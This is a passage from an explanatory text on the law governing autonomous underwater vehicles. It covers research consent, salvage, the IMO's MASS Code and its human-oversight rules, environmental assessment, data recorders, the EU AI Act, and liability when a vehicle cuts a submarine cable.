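A ship in innocent passage must also stop any research or surveying. An owner can program an AUV to surface and switch off its instruments at the boundary, but it should surface well before reaching the boundary because its position error grows as it travels.

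### Research consent and salvage

The rules for research at sea depend more on the activity than on the vehicle. Article 246 of UNCLOS requires a coastal state's consent for scientific research in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. According to experts interviewed for *The use of emerging autonomous technologies for ocean monitoring*, some countries make scientists renew their applications every six months, and some ships have had to leave before permission arrived.

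Drifting instruments have their own notification system. The Argo programme, which has thousands of floats measuring the world's oceans, must tell coastal states in advance about any float that might drift into their waters. One interviewee believed that operators have to turn off some of a float's sensors in certain countries' zones, because governments are more protective of data on marine life or pollution than of temperature data. Operators could program an AUV to do this automatically based on its position. But if they lose permission mid-mission, the AUV will keep collecting data until it next makes contact.

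Salvage law rewards people who voluntarily save property in danger at sea. The 1989 Salvage Convention covers both ships and other property, so a crew that brings in a drifting AUV could claim a reward, up to the value of what they saved, whether or not it counts as a ship. A crew that picks up a glider while it is sending its data has not saved anything, but the mistake is easy to make because a healthy glider at the surface looks much like a lost one. The Strategist reports that Indonesian fishers have caught gliders believed to be Chinese. UNCLOS already requires research equipment to carry identification markings, and owners would do well to add a telephone number.

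### The MASS Code

The IMO (2026) announced the first international safety code for autonomous ships on 21 May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), known as the MASS Code, took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary and sets out what owners and governments "should" do.

The Code covers cargo ships that come under SOLAS. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume. The Code does not cover warships or government ships on non-commercial service. The IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable.

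The adopted chapters of the IMO's Code deal with autonomy one function at a time, even on a ship with people on board. For example, a ship might plan its own route while its crew handles the engines. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, instead reports that the framework defines four levels of autonomy, as the IMO's old scale did.

Owners must carry out a risk assessment and show that the ship is as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. The assessment has to cover single failures and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. Each important risk should have independent layers of protection, with more layers for greater risks. Owners must define an operating envelope and at least one fallback state for when the ship leaves it. They must also be able to test how the ship enters and recovers from that state.

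Much of this resembles a safety case. The Code's chapters cover changes that could make old evidence unreliable, though they don't say how many failure-free voyages would be enough. If an owner changes how the ship operates, the affected part of the risk assessment has to be repeated. The Code gives the example of a control centre that was approved for one ship and takes on a second. Software updates that could affect a system's stability need a new survey. A government can also issue a provisional certificate that limits a ship under test to a particular area and period, much as NASA extended the authority of its rover software in stages.

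A human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene when necessary. The master can work from a control centre on land if nobody is on board. Several masters can share a voyage, but only one may be in charge at any moment, and a new master needs time to understand the situation before taking over. Whoever controls the navigation must be able to override the automatic system immediately, using equipment independent of it. The navigation system may draw up a voyage plan but cannot use or change one without the master's approval.

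IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a timetable for making the rules binding:

- December 2026: the IMO's safety committee sets up a group to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the voluntary Code.
- 2028: work begins on a mandatory version.
- By 1 July 2030: the IMO adopts it.
- 1 January 2032: it enters into force.

*IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by DNV, a company that sets standards for ships and inspects them, calls 2032 the earliest possible date and says the committee may have to revise it. It adds that the IMO could adopt the mandatory version without completing the trial phase. That would be a pity, because regulators will use the trial phase to learn whether masters on land can take over in time.

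### Can an overseen ship be autonomous?

Shani Friedman, who studies the law of the sea at the University of Haifa, sees a contradiction in the Code. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that a ship counts as autonomous because its systems work without human intervention, yet the Code requires human oversight and control. Friedman doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under such rules, and asks whether software on land could replace the remote operator. If so, people would no longer be at the centre of operations, where the IMO says they are; otherwise, the ship might not be autonomous.

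Friedman was working from a draft. Under the adopted text, a process is autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to determine its own actions "under specified conditions". That definition concerns what the equipment can do, so it doesn't conflict with the duty of oversight, which concerns what people must be able to do. For example, a ship can be capable of crossing a bay without help and still have a master on the loop who can stop it. The adopted text also partly settles the question about software on land. Software may carry out and supervise many functions, but the master must be human, and a remote operator is by definition a qualified person.

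Friedman is right that the Code excludes full autonomy in practice. This matters little for a cargo ship with a satellite link, but it creates a real conflict for an AUV, because the conditions that make autonomy necessary also make intervention impossible.

Friedman also asks how the Code fits with UNCLOS, which treats pollution as something that humans do. Friedman suggests that if an autonomous ship spills oil without any human action, the spill might not count as pollution. A state's duty to control pollution from new technologies might then not apply, although its separate duty to prevent pollution from ships would.

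This defence seems unlikely to succeed. The treaty defines pollution as the introduction of harmful substances or energy "by man, directly or indirectly". Someone who sends out a machine that leaks oil has introduced the oil indirectly. The same applies to someone whose AUV gets lost and leaves its batteries on the seabed. If a tribunal ruled otherwise, shipowners would have a reason to remove their crews to avoid liability.

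Friedman also worries that an autonomous ship's sensors might unintentionally gather information about a coastal state, so that its passage would no longer be innocent. Cargo ships can probably manage this risk by limiting what they record. But AUVs are often sent out to gather information, so a suspicious government has good reason to ask what else they recorded.

### Environmental assessment on the high seas

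The BBNJ Agreement, a treaty to protect marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, entered into force on 17 January 2026. Friedman reads it as requiring environmental impact assessments for autonomous ships, possibly with more monitoring than the MASS Code requires.

A state must screen a planned activity if its effects may be more than minor or transitory, or if they are unknown or poorly understood. It must then carry out a full assessment only if there are reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harm. An AUV that takes photographs would hardly ever need one. Using the survey AUV's 100 sampling tubes probably wouldn't require one on ordinary sand, but might on a little-known seamount covered in slow-growing coral.

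A state should be more willing to screen when a vehicle is unsupervised, because a crew that sees coral in the first sample can stop, while the vehicle may go on to take the other 99. An owner who can show that the vehicle stops when it detects coral has a better case for skipping the full assessment.

### What the Code leaves open under water

The MASS Code is for surface ships, and most AUVs would be far too small for it, but a regulator could still borrow from it. The table applies its main provisions to an AUV that is out of contact for ten days.

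| MASS Code provision | Could the AUV's owner meet it? |
|---|---|
| A defined operating envelope | Yes |
| Tested fallback states | Yes in open water, but under ice there may be no safe one |
| A human master who is always responsible | Yes, if this means someone on land who answers for the mission |
| The master can intervene when necessary | No |
| Immediate override of navigation | No |
| A response to a lost connection, including a fallback state if necessary | Only if the owner treats silence as normal |
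| A full record of automated decisions | Yes, if the vehicle comes back |

Both the Code and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons treat a lost connection as a fault. An AUV that entered its fallback state whenever it lost contact would surface soon after diving. A code for underwater vehicles would need a different trigger, such as a missed check-in at the surface. It would also need to replace the master's power to intervene, most obviously with limits set before launch and stronger evidence that the vehicle stays within them.

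For now, voluntary standards cover some of what binding rules do not. Veal and colleagues cite two from 2017: a code for unmanned marine systems from Lloyd's Register, another company that sets ship standards, and an industry code of practice from the trade body Maritime UK. Germanischer Lloyd, which later merged into DNV, issued construction rules for unmanned submersibles in 2009. The Society for Underwater Technology published a recommended code of practice for AUVs in 2000, along with a report on the law.

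National law is patchier. In November 2017, Britain registered its first uncrewed ship, which was built on the hull of a small boat. A 2003 law also lets a British minister apply shipping rules, with changes, to other things used in the water, so the government could write rules for AUVs without first deciding whether they are ships. Britain's code for small workboats has covered remotely operated vessels since 2023, but these are surface craft.

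Veal and colleagues think the smallest vehicles need no special rules until real risks appear, and that regulation should vary with size and task. Waiting is sensible for a glider that measures temperature, but less sensible for a vehicle that drives tubes into the seabed 100 times per mission, because cable owners already know how much a cut costs. A short rule for such vehicles could require a check of the cable charts, a measured miss rate and a named person responsible for the mission.

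### Recorders and incident reports

When nobody witnessed an accident, investigators depend on the machine's own records. The MASS Code requires ships to record enough data to reconstruct everything they did, including their automated decisions. Owners must keep the data for at least 30 days, protect it during an accident and give it to investigators on request. The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, which are like an aircraft's black box, apply to every ship under the Code.

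Keeping records for thirty days would be enough for the survey AUV if the cable company complained promptly, but not for a glider that spends three months at sea, because the record of the first weeks could be gone before anyone collected the vehicle. An AUV's owner should keep the full record of each mission until the time for legal claims has passed. Storage is cheap, and an owner who deletes the data early will seem to be hiding something.

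Ships' recorders include a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks. An AUV in open water could carry a small one, but under an ice shelf the capsule would be pinned against the ice, like the vehicle. Sending a summary whenever someone is in range would protect the evidence better. At 200 bytes per landing, a summary of the survey AUV's 100 landings would total 20,000 bytes and take 32 seconds to send at 5 kilobits per second. A supply boat passing on day eight could collect most of the evidence about the cut cable.

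Reporting accidents to other operators would be just as useful. Ran's 40 clean missions could not rule out a loss rate of 7 per cent. If ten operators each had 40 clean missions, the combined 400 would indicate a loss rate below 1 per cent, provided their vehicles and waters were similar enough to count as one group. They would never be quite alike, but an insurer would still learn more from a rough pool than from one team's history.

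The IMO's experience-building phase will collect operational data on autonomous surface ships, and governments could set up something similar for AUVs. Reports of near misses would be the most valuable, such as a landing two metres from a cable that the classifier had not detected. Owners may be reluctant to record near misses if a claimant could later use the records in court. Aviation authorities deal with this by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially, and a scheme for AUVs would probably need the same protection.

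### The EU's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Designers must ensure that people can understand and override these systems, and can stop them safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. This requirement does not yet apply, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Military systems are exempt, as are systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

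Most survey AUVs would probably fall outside the high-risk class. That class includes AI used as a safety component in running certain essential services, such as gas or electricity supply. An AUV that can close a wellhead valve might qualify if the well supplies gas, though lawyers could dispute whether production counts as supply.

If it does, its makers can't excuse a lack of oversight simply because the vehicle is out of contact. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, which leaves some room for limits set before launch. But a vehicle at a docking station can be connected by cable, so a regulator would be entitled to ask why it has no working stop button.

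### Who pays for the cable

A person who damages a submarine cable can face criminal charges as well as owe compensation. Article 112 of UNCLOS (United Nations, 2015) allows all states to lay cables on the bed of the high seas, and Article 113 requires states to make it an offence to break one wilfully or through culpable negligence. *Protection of underseas cables in Article 113 in UNCLOS is insufficient* (UNCLOS Debate) explains that the offence covers both ships flying a state's flag and persons subject to its jurisdiction. The survey company can therefore be guilty even if its AUV is not a ship. But many states have never passed laws creating the offence, and Hunt (2025), a specialist in international arbitration, notes that states do not have universal jurisdiction over such cases.

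Recent legal work concentrates on sabotage. The International Law Association's *Submarine Cables and Pipelines under International Law* (2026) sets out what states may do about intentional damage, although it acknowledges that ordinary fishing and shipping cause most damage. If an AUV damages a cable after misclassifying it as sand, that damage is also accidental. For the cable company, the main question is who pays for the repair.

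Suppose a repair costs €2 million. The survey has a 5 per cent chance of causing a cut, so the expected cost is €100,000. Landing only when the classifier is very confident lowers the chance to about 1 per cent and the expected cost to €20,000. This stricter setting saves €80,000 per mission on average but loses some samples. The repair cost and the sample values below are invented.

Under *negligence*, the owner pays only for harm caused by carelessness. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, proposed that an owner is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If the lost samples are worth €50,000, the owner should have used the stricter setting and must pay for the cut. At €120,000, the owner was not careless, and the cable company bears the loss.

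In a negligence claim, the cable company has to show what the owner did wrong, but the owner holds the logs, the test results and the mission order. Codes of practice help by giving a court a standard for judging the owner's conduct. They can also protect careful owners, because Veal and colleagues note that without such rules it is easier to argue after an accident that the owner failed to take proper measures.

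*Strict liability* makes the robot's owner pay for a cut cable however careful the mission was. The owner still has a reason to choose the stricter setting whenever it is worth the money, and also has a reason to make fewer landings. At that setting, each landing costs cable owners €200 on average, so a robot owner who has to pay that cost will skip a sample worth only €100. Under negligence, the robot's owner will probably take the sample, because courts seldom ask whether a careful survey needed so many.

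Maritime law already has a rule of this kind for cable owners. Under the 1884 telegraph cable convention, in Centre for International Law's *CIL Selected Documents on Submarine Cables* (2011), a cable owner who breaks another company's cable while laying or repairing their own must pay for the repair. Article 114 of UNCLOS repeats the rule. If nobody could prove carelessness, a cable company whose repair robot cut another company's cable would still have to pay, while a survey company whose AUV did the same damage might pay nothing. It is hard to see why liability should depend on the purpose of the dive.

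*Product liability* shifts the claim to the manufacturer. A new EU directive requires member states to apply updated rules to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help someone injured by an AUV.

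The directive would not help the cable company, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A diver hurt by a surfacing AUV could sue its manufacturer, and so could the owner of a private yacht that the AUV damaged. The cable company would have to prove negligence under national law instead. The survey company could try to recover the money from its suppliers, if its contracts allow that.

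The islanders who lost their internet connection would probably get nothing under any of these rules. Courts in many countries do not compensate people for purely financial losses when somebody else owned the damaged property.

The AUV's legal status could also affect how much its owner has to pay. International rules let shipowners cap their total liability according to the size of the ship. If the AUV is a ship, or if its work counts as part of the mother ship's operation, its owner may be able to use a cap. Owners lose the cap only if they meant to cause the loss, or were reckless and knew that it would probably happen. An owner who had read the 5 per cent figure would know that the loss was possible, but not that it was probable, and so would keep the cap, though they could still be fully to blame morally.

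*Compulsory insurance* ensures that somebody can pay for harm, though it doesn't decide who is liable. Existing schemes are for vessels much larger than a survey AUV. The wreck removal convention requires insurance for ships of 300 gross tonnage or more, and the convention on pollution from ships' fuel requires it only above 1,000. A small company could therefore launch an AUV uninsured, and if the AUV cut a cable and the company went bankrupt, the cable's owner might not be compensated.

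An insurer would also want to know the miss rate before launch in order to price the risk. At a 5 per cent chance of a cut, the premium would be at least €100,000, and the stricter setting would lower it to about €20,000. A survey company with no measured miss rate and only 40 clean missions could not rule out a 7 per cent chance, and might have to pay €140,000. The 20 or so landings over known cables that a trainer would need to get started cost far less than the difference.

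For vehicles that touch the seabed unsupervised, strict liability with compulsory insurance seems best, because the owner chooses the classifier, the number of landings and the amount of testing, and holds nearly all the evidence. Cable companies can also reduce the risk by burying their cables and publishing accurate positions, so an owner should pay less, or nothing, if the cable was far from its charted position and the company knew it. The main cost would fall on universities and small research institutes, whose premiums could exceed the value of a modest survey. Governments that want the science could subsidise the insurance, which would be fairer than leaving cable companies to pay for the damage themselves.
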